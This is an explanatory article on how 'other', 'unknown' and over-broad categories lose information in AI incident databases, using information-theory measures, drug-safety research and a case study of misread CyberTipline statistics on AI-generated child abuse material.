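# Catch-All Categories in AI Incident Reporting: How Vague Entries Lose Information and How to Prevent It

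## What is an AI incident report, and what counts as a catch-all category?

An AI incident report is an account of an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm, or came close to it. For example, a self-driving car might hit a cyclist, a fraudster might clone a relative's voice, or a lawyer might file a brief that cites court cases a chatbot made up. Reports go to regulators, companies, charities or public databases. Aviation and nuclear power have collected incident reports for decades. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that incident reporting has two purposes, learning from failures to prevent them from recurring and holding someone responsible for them, but few schemes achieve both.

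A report usually combines free text, called the narrative, with structured fields, which are questions that the reporter answers from a fixed list or in a fixed format. The categories on those lists, with their definitions, make up the taxonomy. A catch-all category is one that covers events of very different kinds, whether its label is "other" or sounds specific. Readers can learn a great deal about one event from its narrative, but statistics come mostly from the structured fields. If the reporter picks "other", or if the only label that fits is too broad, the event is counted, but readers of the statistics learn very little about what went wrong or whether it is becoming more common.

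### What counts as an incident

There is no single agreed definition of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by an American non-profit, uses a broad one. Its *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The event need only be alleged, because the editors do not rule on whether each claim is true. They do ask whether the harm would probably have happened without the AI system, and they reject stories in which AI is only incidental.

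Near harm, which most safety fields call a near miss, is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The database's editors also require that something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, starts instead from harm that has occurred. Under the definitions in the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, an AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

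- injury or damage to health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard".

Suppose a bank clerk stops a customer who is about to send money to a scammer using a cloned voice. The AI Incident Database would count this near miss as an incident, but under the OECD's wording it fits better as a hazard. Two sources can therefore publish different numbers of "AI incidents" without either being wrong. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, found the same split across the field, with most policy definitions requiring actual harm and others also allowing potential harm.

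### Misuse and malfunction

The word "incident" was a compromise. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, recalls rejecting "accident", "failure" and "malfunction" because they leave out intentional harm. A misuse report describes a person who deliberately used an AI system to do harm, as in a deepfake scam, where the software may have worked exactly as designed. A malfunction report describes a system that did something contrary to its task or to reasonable expectations, as in the case of the invented court citations.

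This difference affects which questions are worth asking. An engineer who reads a malfunction report wants to know the model, the version, the task and the safeguards. For misuse, the offender's method and choice of victim may matter more than any technical detail. A taxonomy built for malfunctions can therefore fail on misuse even when the reporter knows everything. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe this problem with a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technical cause of failure, because a malicious deepfake may involve no technical failure. They suggest not applying the taxonomy to such cases. If a form required an answer anyway, an honest reporter would have little choice but to select "other".

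An event can be both an attack on an AI system and a failure of it, as when an attacker talks a customer-support chatbot into handing over someone's account. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways of looking at an event. This seems right, and it means that a field allowing only one of them will put similar events in different categories.

### Who collects the reports

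Some schemes compile their records from news and public submissions. Anyone can submit a source to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The collection held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor. A "report" there is usually a news article or similar document, and several can describe one incident. The OECD's monitor relies on software to process articles from a news service that handles more than 150,000 a day. Language models separate incidents and hazards from unrelated events, and another model fills in the type of harm, the severity, the country and the people affected. Both collections reflect what the press chooses to cover. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms and lean towards sudden, dramatic events reported in English.

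Other reporting schemes are required by law. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, runs one of the most detailed. Its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021, requires named manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 impose reporting duties on AI companies more generally, though Mengesha and colleagues judged in 2026 that such laws still left the vast majority of AI deployments uncovered.

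Tip lines pass reports of suspected misuse to people who can act on them, often the police. In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children runs the CyberTipline, which receives reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and from online platforms. A single "Generative AI" checkbox marks the reports that involve AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center receives complaints about online fraud. In both, AI is one detail of a suspected crime, and the person who reports it may have seen a fake image or heard a fake voice without knowing which tool produced it.

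### From event to statistic

NHTSA is unusually open about the gaps in its own data, so a car crash is a good example of how reports lose detail. Suppose a privately owned car with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, hits a barrier and the air bag inflates.

The car may have recorded little about whether driver assistance was on, and it may be unable to send that record to the manufacturer. In that case, the manufacturer learns of the crash only if somebody contacts it. If the owner does not mention driver assistance and no other evidence points to it, the manufacturer may have nothing to report, and the crash would then be missing from the database rather than vaguely recorded.

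If the manufacturer receives notice of a crash, NHTSA gives it five days to file a form, whether or not it has verified the facts. By then the manufacturer may know that the air bag inflated but not what the road surface was like or whether anyone was hurt. It must send an update if new information arrives, but it does not have to look for any, so an "unknown" on the original form can stay in the file permanently.

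The manufacturer chooses the categories in its report to NHTSA, which reproduces the answers as submitted and adds only five fields of its own, such as identification numbers and the submission date. In other schemes, a separate person or program, called a coder, assigns the categories after the report comes in. These coders, such as an editor at the AI Incident Database or a language model at the OECD, can use only the information in the sources. Human coders also interpret the same source differently. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced this disagreement but did not eliminate it.

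More detail can be lost when NHTSA publishes the reports. Manufacturers may ask it to keep three of the public fields confidential, including the narrative, so an entry that reads "Unknown, see Narrative" may send the public to a redacted text. NHTSA also omits a report from its charts if the latest entry for the type of automation engaged is "Unknown, see Narrative", though the crash is still listed in a separate "Other" data file.

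Whether missing detail can be recovered depends on where it was lost. A fact the car never recorded may be gone. A fact a coder overlooked is still in the narrative, and the regulator can still read what it has redacted for everyone else.

### Five entries that look alike

People might file several reports of voice-cloning scams on a form with one field for the technology involved. Any of the entries below could appear in that field, but none would let an analyst count the voice-cloning cases.

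| Entry | How it got there | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | The list has no category that fits a cloned voice | Add one, and recode old reports from their narratives |
| "Unknown" | Nobody has yet established what the caller used | Investigate, then update the report |
| "Synthetic media, type not specified" | The reporter or coder gave the general class and stopped there | Ask a follow-up question, or recode from the narrative |
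| "Generative AI" | The answer is correct, and the list offers nothing finer | Split the category |
| Blank | The reporter skipped the field, the field did not apply or did not yet exist, or somebody removed the answer | Give each of these its own code |

Only "other" and the over-broad "Generative AI" are catch-all categories in the strict sense. "Synthetic media, type not specified" is an unspecified code, which gives the general class of an event but not its type. "Unknown" and a blank are missing answers. A remedy for one of these problems tends not to work for the others. A longer list of technologies doesn't help when nobody knows the missing fact, and asking the reporter for more detail helps little if the form has no place to record it. The over-broad category is probably the easiest to overlook, since the reporter did nothing wrong and counting "other" entries will not reveal it.

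"Unknown" also combines two kinds of missing facts that Paeth and colleagues separate: those unavailable to the person reporting, and those that are unattainable, for instance because they were never logged or someone destroyed the records. Follow-up can help with unavailable facts but not unattainable ones, so some gaps will remain even where the law requires companies to report.

Forms can keep many of these cases apart. The data dictionary for NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, which covers the version in use until June 2025, lists "None", "Other, see Narrative" and "Unknown" as separate values for the type of driver. Elsewhere it has separate markings for "not applicable" and for redacted text. A blank serial number is still ambiguous, however. It typically means that the company gave the vehicle identification number instead, but it may also mean that the company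 reported the number as unknown.

By contrast, Atherton and McGregor tell editors of the AI Incident Database not to use "Unknown" as a tag for the people and organisations involved. Editors should enter a role that the source supports, such as "scammers", and leave the specific name out if even the role is uncertain. An "Unknown" tag conveys no useful role and distorts totals by lumping unrelated actors together. But a blank no longer shows whether an editor searched and found nothing or never searched. The guide allows a brief note where a later editor could not reconstruct the uncertainty, which helps people who read single records more than people who count them.

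One taxonomy that Paeth and colleagues discuss marks each label as "known" or "potential". A coder who has a good guess about the cause but no proof can then record it as "potential" instead of entering "unknown" or presenting the guess as fact.

### Why a taxonomy needs a place for the unforeseen

Even a good list of categories will probably need an "other". In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star describe an ideal classification system, whose categories do not overlap and cover everything in their domain. No working system they had examined met that standard, and they doubted that any could. What does not fit ends up in what they call residual categories, which *Enacting silence* (Star and Bowker, 2007) defines as those that a given classification system cannot formally represent.

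Such leftovers can matter a great deal. *Residual Categories* (Star, 2010) gives the example of the official list of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, which reserves codes ending in 99 for jobs "not elsewhere classified" and had 77 such categories in use. An occupation goes into one of them if too few people hold it. The rule is reasonable for labour statistics, but it puts the Prime Minister among the leftovers, and a similar rule for diseases would put a rare case of bubonic plague there too. Star writes that early AIDS cases among people who were not gay men remained unclassified for several years. The first reports of a new kind of AI failure will also be rare, and if the taxonomy predates the failure, "other" may be the only accurate category for them.

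Without a catch-all category, the reporter still has to enter something. Bowker and Star studied the history of the International Classification of Diseases, the World Health Organization's list of illnesses and causes of death. They found that residual categories let people signal uncertainty where a forced choice would have created a false impression of knowledge. But lazy or rushed doctors would overuse these categories, so the list's designers spread "not elsewhere classified" throughout the classification and never made it a top-level category. An AI taxonomy could do the same. For example, "other synthetic media" leaves room for a technique that nobody foresaw and still gives the analyst more information than "other".

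Even a well-placed "other" category will grow as technology changes. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy that sorts incidents by technical method and predates the transformer, the design behind today's language models. It would now put most incidents under "other". Continually revising the taxonomy would fix that, but figures from different years would no longer be comparable.

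## How much information does a catch-all category lose, and how is the loss measured?

How much information a catch-all category loses depends on how many reports it holds and how varied they are. If "other" holds 300 reports of a single new fault, the database has lost little more than the fault's name, which an editor can supply after reading a few of them. But when the 300 reports describe unrelated events, readers can learn almost nothing about any of them from the label. Information theory can combine the number and variety of reports in one figure.

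### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about an answer before hearing it. The usual unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. An incident that could equally well be any of four types has an entropy of two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify the type. If one type is much more common than the rest, the entropy is lower, since a guess would usually be right. Where p(x) is the share of incidents of type x, the formula is:

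H(X) = −Σ p(x) × log₂ p(x)

Mutual information is the part of this uncertainty that a label removes, on average, for someone who reads it. If every specific label in a database is correct, a reader who sees "type B" has no uncertainty left, and whatever remains concerns the reports marked "other". So:

information kept = H(X) − P(other) × H(X | other)

Here P(other) is the share of reports in the catch-all category, and H(X | other) is the entropy of the true types inside it.

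Suppose that of 1,000 incidents, 400 are type A, 300 B, 200 C and 100 D. The entropy of the types is 1.85 bits per incident, which is how much information a reader would get from perfect labels. If reporters send a random 40% of each type to "other", the mix of types inside "other" is the same as the mix outside. Those entries therefore carry no information about type, and the database keeps an average of 1.85 − 0.4 × 1.85 = 1.11 bits per incident.

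More realistically, reporters might find A easy to recognise and D hard, and send 10% of A, 30% of B, 50% of C and 90% of D to "other". That category then holds 320 reports with an entropy of 1.93 bits, and the database keeps 1.85 − 0.32 × 1.93 = 1.23 bits per report.

| | True figures | Recorded, random loss | Recorded, selective loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 400 | 240 | 360 |
| Type B | 300 | 180 | 210 |
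| Type C | 200 | 120 | 100 |
| Type D | 100 | 60 | 10 |
| "Other" | 0 | 400 | 320 |
| Information kept | 1.85 bits | 1.11 bits | 1.23 bits |
| D's share of classified reports | 10% | 10% | 1.5% |

### Lost bits and bias are different harms

Selective loss can give a more misleading picture than random loss even when it removes fewer bits, as it does here. Type D makes up 10% of incidents but only 1.5% of the classified reports under selective loss. Under random loss, the analyst has fewer classified reports, but they still show the right proportions.

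Bias has to be measured separately. In *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death*, Phillips, Lozano and colleagues (2014) measure how far vague death records distort a country's statistics. They add up the absolute errors in each cause's share of deaths, divide by the largest possible total error, and subtract the result from one. In the worked example, random loss scores 100% and selective loss about 85%. When Phillips and colleagues simulated national records in which 20% of deaths had garbage codes (causes that are useless or nearly useless for public health), the score was 87%. The measure requires the true shares, so it suits simulations and audits better than routine monitoring. It is also an average, so it can hide a large loss in one category, as in the worked example, where the database scores about 85% despite losing nine-tenths of type D.

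American overdose records show how large such a bias can be. Death certificates often leave out which drug was involved. Ruhm (2016), in *Drug poisoning deaths in the United States, 1999–2012*, estimated what the 2012 figures would have been if every certificate had named at least one type of drug. Opioid painkillers appeared in 38.6% of the deaths as recorded and 54.3% after the adjustment. The 54.3% is a prediction from a statistical model, but the recorded figure is almost certainly too low, because it misses deaths in which an opioid painkiller was involved but not written down.

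### Why merging categories never adds information

If a database merges types C and D into one category, it keeps 1.57 bits instead of 1.85. No choice of categories to merge could raise the figure. Anyone with the detailed labels can produce the merged ones by ignoring a distinction, and can then do every analysis that the merged data allow. Somebody with only the merged labels cannot go back. (A coder who rereads the narratives can, but that coder is using information from outside the field.)

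The merged C-and-D category contains no "other" entries at all, yet it has cost the database 0.28 bits.

A form that offers no "other" can lose even more information. Suppose the reporters who sent a random 40% of incidents to "other" must now pick a type, and they all pick A because it is first on the list. This in effect merges "other" with A. The information kept falls from 1.11 bits to 0.89, and A appears to make up 64% of incidents when the true share is 40%. The database looks complete, but it now contains false precision, meaning specific answers given without grounds.

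Phillips and colleagues simulated the effect of shortening the list of causes of death and found that accuracy declined modestly at first, then more steeply as the list became very short. So a designer can probably drop some distinctions from a long list without losing much information, provided that nobody needs those distinctions.

### What the data can rule out

An analyst who sees only the recorded labels does not know whether the loss was random or selective. One option is to assume nothing about the "other" reports and calculate the lowest and highest share each type could have. In the selective example, 10 reports are definitely type D. If none of the 320 "other" reports are D, its share is 1%. If they all are, its share is 33%. The true share of 10% is inside this range, but the range is so wide that type D could be either negligible or the second most common type of incident.

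The width of the range always equals the share of reports in "other", here 32 percentage points. With random loss, the range for D is 6% to 46%, which is wider even though the classified reports are unbiased. The analyst cannot know that the classified reports are unbiased without looking inside "other".

Researchers call such ranges identification bounds. Unlike an ordinary margin of error, they do not narrow with more data of the same quality. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) reports bounds of 27% to 42% for the share of incidents that caused actual harm, among those involving an AI agent's own actions. Bounds can also test a conclusion. Some death certificates used in *Using Poison Center Exposure Calls to Predict Methadone Poisoning Deaths* did not name the substance, so the researchers reran their analysis with 0% of those deaths attributed to methadone,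 then 5%, and so on up to 100%. A finding that holds at every step does not depend on how many of the unspecified deaths were due to methadone.

### False trends

A change in how people fill in the form can look like a change in how many incidents happen. Suppose exactly 100 incidents of type D happen every year. In the first year, reporters file 20% of every type under "other", and the database shows 80 cases of D. In the second year they file 40% under "other", and the database shows 60, so type D seems to have fallen by a quarter. If better training then brings the catch-all share back down to 20%, D seems to rise by a third, and the people who improved the data may have to explain the apparent increase.

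If the loss is random, analysts can correct for it by calculating each type's share of classified reports. D accounts for 80 of 800 classified reports in the first year and 60 of 600 in the second, which is 10% both times. Analysts should therefore publish these shares next to raw counts. But the correction fails if the additional "other" reports come mostly from one type. If reporters in the second year put 70 of the 100 D cases in "other" and the total in "other" was still 400, D would be 30 of 600 classified reports, and its share would seem to have halved to 5%.

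Without an assumption about how many "other" entries are D cases, the data cannot show whether D cases rose or fell. The true number could be anywhere from 80 to 280 in the first year and from 60 to 460 in the second.

### Why rare and new hazards suffer most

Reporters recorded type D poorly in the selective example because they did not recognise it, and rare types are those they are least likely to have seen before. A new hazard is even harder to record accurately because it has no category yet.

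A new kind of failure might have five cases in one year, all filed under "other" along with 320 unrelated reports. If there are ten cases the next year and the number of unrelated reports stays the same, the catch-all category grows from 325 reports to 330, a rise of 1.5%. A count of that size would vary by about 18 from year to year through chance alone, so nobody looking at the totals would notice the increase. If the failure had its own category, the count would double from five to ten. That could also be chance, but an analyst could read all ten reports in an afternoon to check.

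Entropy is a poor guide to the loss of rare incident types because it averages over all reports. Knowing whether each report belongs to a type with five cases in 1,000 provides less than 0.05 bits per report. A database could therefore lose the type completely and still score well on information kept, even if the five cases were early signs of something dangerous.

### What drug-safety research has found about fine and coarse terms

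The argument so far for long, detailed lists assumes that there are enough reports to say something about each category. If there are only a few, a detailed list may spread them so thinly that no category stands out. *A case report*, a paper on grouping terms for drug side effects, says that precise coding requires many specific terms, but if nothing links those terms, the data for each are sparse and warning signs are harder to detect.

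Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. They collect reports of suspected side effects and code them with MedDRA, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities, which arranges medical terms in a hierarchy. Near the bottom are Preferred Terms such as "Meningitis". Above them are progressively broader groups, and separate lists called Standardised MedDRA Queries gather terms that relate to one medical condition. Software then searches for signals, pairs of a drug and an event that appear together more often than expected. One common measure is the "information component":

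IC = log₂ [P(drug and event) / (P(drug) × P(event))]

A value of 0 means that the pair occurs as often as it would by chance, and 1 means twice as often. (Mutual information is the average of this same quantity over all combinations of two variables.)

Pearson, Hauben and colleagues (2009), in *Influence of the MedDRA registered hierarchy on pharmacovigilance data mining results*, compared three levels of detail for 26 drugs, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from 2001 to 2005. They measured the percentage of signals that pointed to side effects missing from the drug's original label but with some support in published evidence. With all three detection algorithms tested, the percentage was lowest for Preferred Terms, higher for the next level up and highest for the Standardised Queries. This is evidence for coarser terms, although a broad group of events may simply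 have more chances to match something in the literature. An analyst who gets a signal for a broad group must also still examine the individual terms to learn which event is responsible.

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) describes the detailed Preferred Terms as a good choice for routine screening and notes that no formally defined grouping had proven better. It allows one exception, for terms that are effectively synonyms, meaning that someone reporting a single patient might not be able to choose between them without a specialist's evaluation. The same test would be sensible for an AI incident form, because keeping two categories that reporters cannot tell apart adds noise.

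The most detailed recent comparison is by Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Similarity‐Informed Bayesian Borrowing for Quantitative Signal Detection of Adverse Events*. They took 69 drugs that the FDA approved in 2015 and 2016, and 2,337 side effects that appeared on their labels only later. They checked whether each method, using reports from 2015 to 2019, would have raised an alert before the label changed.

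Two of their methods keep the detailed terms but "borrow" evidence from related ones. If a drug has only two reports of mouth ulcers, the calculation also uses reports of similar complaints for the same drug. One version borrows equally from every term in the same broad MedDRA group. The other gives more weight to terms that are closer in meaning, wherever they are in the hierarchy. In the table, sensitivity is the percentage of later-confirmed side effects that a method detected in time, and precision is the percentage of its alerts that were correct.

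| Method | Sensitivity | Precision | Sensitivity with three or fewer reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed terms alone | 50.1% | 16.1% | 10.9% |
| Detailed terms alone, looser alert threshold | 55.6% | 14.2% | 20.1% |
| Borrowing within broad groups | 55.7% | 13.9% | 24.8% |
| Borrowing by similarity of meaning | 57.0% | 14.5% | 26.0% |

Overall, the broad groups did barely better than a looser threshold on the detailed terms would have, but they helped when reports were scarce. With three or fewer reports of a drug-event pair, detailed terms alone caught about one side effect in nine, while either kind of borrowing caught about one in four. Borrowing by similarity also raised alerts more than five months earlier, on average, than detailed terms alone. All the methods produced mostly false alarms, so they are ways to decide which reports to read first.

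A group's contents seem to matter more than its size. In an earlier version of the paper, Haguinet, Painter and colleagues (2025) traced several individual signals. Meningitis belongs to a broad group called "Infections - pathogen unspecified", along with pneumonia and the common cold, and borrowing from these unrelated illnesses diluted the signal. Swelling of the limbs belongs to "General system disorders NEC" (not elsewhere classified). For the first six quarters, borrowing within that group pulled the estimate from about 1.5 to below 1, partly because the group also included fatigue. But for mouth ulcers, the group consisted of other mouth conditions, and borrowing from them produced an alert more than a year earlier than the detailed term alone. The researchers chose these cases to show the advantages of their method, so the cases illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it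 is.

Other studies give mixed results, and no single level of detail is best for every purpose. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* describes separate tests in which grouping terms could increase the number of signals but did not necessarily reveal them sooner. The researchers suspected that their groups were too large. *Generalized enrichment analysis improves the detection of adverse drug events*, which searched medical literature instead of reports, found that one standard method did better with terms from a fixed, fairly broad level of a medical hierarchy than with terms selected for how specific they were.

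This is consistent with the rule that merging never adds information, because borrowing works by keeping the detailed labels, which analysts can later regroup. Most types of AI incident have few reports, so the result for sparse data is probably the most relevant one. It suggests that an AI database should record detail and group it during analysis. It is harder to say how well similarity-based borrowing would transfer, because it depends on a mature map of how medical terms relate to each other, and AI incidents have nothing comparable.

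### Practical measures

People who run real databases don't know the true type of every incident, so they can't directly calculate how much information their categories keep. They can learn most of what that calculation would show from a few simpler measures.

- **Catch-all share by field.** This is the fraction of reports whose value in a given field is a catch-all category, unknown or blank. An overall average hides the fields that matter, since a form can be 95% complete because everyone fills in the date. The components should also be available separately, because "unknown" and "other" have different remedies. Phillips and colleagues went a step further and gave half weight to vague codes that still carry some information about the cause of death, though they acknowledge that the figure of one half is arbitrary.

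- **Catch-all share by reporter.** Large differences between reporters who see similar events suggest that habits or office policies are responsible. *Methodological Complexities in Quantifying Rates of Fatal Opioid-Related Overdose* gives an example from American overdose deaths. In states with a centralised medical examiner, death certificates named specific drugs in 92% of cases on average, against 62% in states that relied on coroners. Ranking the states by recorded opioid deaths can therefore be misleading, in the same way as comparing years with different catch-all shares.

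- **Agreement between coders.** Two people classify the same reports without seeing each other's answers. The percentage on which they agree is a poor measure by itself, because a large catch-all category inflates it. If there are two categories and both coders put 90% of reports into "other" at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance, and it would give these coders a score of zero. Independence is essential. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check all 487 records in their registry, but published no agreement figure because that person could see the original labels.

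- **The fraction of "other" reports that an expert can reclassify.** An expert reads a random sample from the catch-all category and tries to assign a specific type. If most of them fit an existing category, the reporters or the instructions are at fault. If they fit together into a category that does not exist yet, the list needs changing, and if the expert cannot place them at all, the facts are probably missing. Reclassifying reports also narrows the bounds. In the selective example, suppose an expert reads all 320 "other" reports and can place half of them, including 45 cases of type D. The possible range for D's share shrinks from 1%–33% to 5.5%–21.5%.

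A low catch-all share can still mislead if the named categories are too broad. Phillips and colleagues found that Gabon's death records from 2001 to 2006 contained no garbage codes, which would have put the country among the best in its region, but only because Gabon had reported just a handful of very broad causes of death. To catch this problem, an expert should also sample the largest named categories and check whether the events in each have much in common.

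## What happened when reports about AI and child abuse shared one checkbox?

The clearest documented loss of information in AI misuse reporting happened at the CyberTipline, the American tip line for suspected child sexual exploitation. In 2025, journalists and lawmakers concluded from its figures that companies had reported hundreds of thousands of cases of AI-generated child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Most of those reports did not involve AI-generated material, but the public did not find out for six months.

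### What a tick could mean

American law requires online companies to report any CSAM they become aware of to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the CyberTipline. The law does not specify what the reports must contain (The Washington Times, 2026). According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the tip line received 21.3 million reports in 2025, more than 99% of them from companies.

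NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* says NCMEC began counting AI-related reports in January 2023. That October, NCMEC added an option to its reporting form for marking a file as AI-generated. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* includes a picture of the form from February 2024, which shows "Generative AI" as one of several checkboxes for each file, along with "Potential Meme".

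The technical documentation gives the box a narrow meaning, that the file's content is believed to be AI-generated. Companies used it more loosely. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, draws on interviews that she and her Stanford colleagues held with companies and with NCMEC. A tick could mean any of these:

- a user had made new abuse images with an AI tool
- a user had typed a request for such images
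- a user had tried to upload a known abuse image as part of a prompt
- the company had found known abuse images in data it had collected to train a model

The first three cases involve a user whom the police can try to trace, but the last may involve only a web address, and the most useful response may be to get the image taken down. A company could explain in the free-text box which case it meant, but it did not have to. NCMEC described this ambiguity to the Stanford researchers in February 2025, five months before the figures made the news.

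### How people read the 485,000 reports

In July 2025 the New York Times wrote that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports about AI and child abuse in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The story also ran in The Star as *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025). Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports, OpenAI 75,000, and Stability AI, which runs a well-known image generator, fewer than 30.

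The story described all 485,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM. In hindsight, the ranking of companies suggested that they were not all reporting the same thing, though a senior NCMEC official explained the ranking by saying that companies with high numbers usually look harder. A day later, the newspaper ran a correction adding that the figure included attempts to create material, as Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts, but this was still wrong about most of the reports.

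Other outlets repeated the original reading, including Engadget in *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet*. Pfefferkorn also found it in a Senate bill's press release, which cited the New York Times as evidence that AI-generated material was spreading at an alarming rate. The bill aimed to keep CSAM out of AI models, which is what Amazon had been trying to do when it filed its reports.

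AI-generated abuse material did increase at the time. The same newspaper story cites the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British non-profit that had identified 1,286 AI-generated abuse videos in the first half of 2025, compared with two in the first half of 2024. The IWF's own analysts identified the videos, so the count does not depend on what a company meant by ticking the checkbox. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) gives a total of 8,029 realistic images and videos for all of 2025.

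### What Amazon had been reporting

On 29 January 2026 Bloomberg published an investigation, which The Star also ran as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). Amazon had been scanning data it planned to use to train AI models. Its software compared each file's hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with the hashes of known abuse images. Amazon said that none of its reports concerned AI-generated material. If that is true, at most 105,000 of the 485,000 reports, or about 22%, could have involved such material.

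NCMEC could do almost nothing with Amazon's reports. Fallon McNulty, who heads the CyberTipline, told Bloomberg that they gave little or no information about where the images came from, who had shared them or whether they were still online. Amazon replied that it did not have this information because of how it sourced the data. But NCMEC later told the Senate that an Amazon representative had said the company designed its systems not to collect or keep such details, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation*.

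Some people who corrected the story then understated the problem. Pfefferkorn concluded that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM and that reports of it were very rare. She relied partly on McNulty's remark that, Amazon aside, AI-related reports arrived in "really, really small volumes". But two months later NCMEC published figures that implied about 400,000 AI-related reports from everyone other than Amazon, so McNulty may have been thinking only of training data.

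### Nearly all of them were false alarms

On the day of the Bloomberg story, Pfefferkorn wrote that every Amazon report seemed to match a known image of a real victim. But Amazon had also told Bloomberg that it set its matching threshold low to avoid missing anything, and that this produced many false positives. The next day, NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that it had learned of the problem only the previous week.

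In an April letter to Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had filed 1,098,047 reports from its training-data scans in 2025. After human review, it confirmed 4,376 as CSAM and retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%), which it judged to be false positives.

This supersedes the belief that all the reports matched known material. Even if all 4,376 confirmed cases came from the first half of the year, almost 99% of the 380,000 reports in the July headline would have been false alarms.

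### What the 2025 total contains now

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), published on 31 March, gave the first breakdown of the full year's AI-related reports. By August NCMEC had cut the total from 1.5 million to just over 400,000.

| Type of report | March 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services, no actionable information | 1.1 million | No longer listed |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
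| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it from an uploaded file and text prompts | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users engaging with or altering a CSAM file with AI, without text prompts | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
| Some link to generative AI, but not enough information to say how it was used | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
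| **Total as NCMEC gives it** | **1.5 million** | **400,000+** |

About half of the remaining reports still have only an unspecified code, which does not show how anyone used AI. This group grew by about 67,000 between March and August. NCMEC does not explain why, but the March categories added up to roughly 70,000 fewer than the total, so it may have moved those uncategorized reports into this group.

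The gap makes it hard to tell how common AI-generated CSAM is. Users generated or possessed it in at least 7,000 reports, about 2% of the total, but the share would be 52% if all the unexplained reports were of this type too.

The trend is also uncertain. Amazon's AI account filed 30,759 reports in 2024, according to Pfefferkorn. AI-related reports from everyone else rose about elevenfold in 2025 if NCMEC included Amazon's reports in its 2024 count of 67,000, or about sixfold if it didn't. Some of the rise may come from companies looking harder or labelling more.

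Even the more detailed figures are easy to misread. NCMEC adds three categories to get 182,000 reports of people possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI-made CSAM. Google's *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, August 2026) described the same 182,000 as reports "involving AI-generated content". Most of them are in the category for engaging with or altering an existing file, and a report in that category does not establish that the AI tool produced anything.

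### The AI-generated files that companies did not mark

While the count of AI-related reports was far too high, companies were marking too few AI-generated files. Between January 2023 and December 2025, NCMEC staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while companies had marked just over 11,000.

Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on 52 interviews, found that mainstream platforms report the CSAM they discover without systematically checking whether AI made it. This leaves NCMEC and the police to work it out. An unticked box could therefore mean either that the image is a photograph of a real child or that nobody checked.

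Google has now automated the labelling. In 30 days its software labelled about 50,000 files as likely to be wholly or partly AI-generated, more than four times as many as all companies had labelled in the previous three years. The labels should help investigators decide which cases to look at first. But they will also make the number of company-labelled AI files rise sharply in 2026, whether or not offenders are producing more AI material.

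The figure of 11,000 also raises doubts about the usual account of what went wrong. Pfefferkorn says Amazon ticked the box 380,000 times. If companies marked only about 11,000 files, NCMEC must either have left Amazon's ticks out of that figure or identified Amazon's reports as AI-related some other way. The second seems more likely, because the reports came from an account called "Amazon AI Services" and did not include the files, so there may have been nothing to mark.

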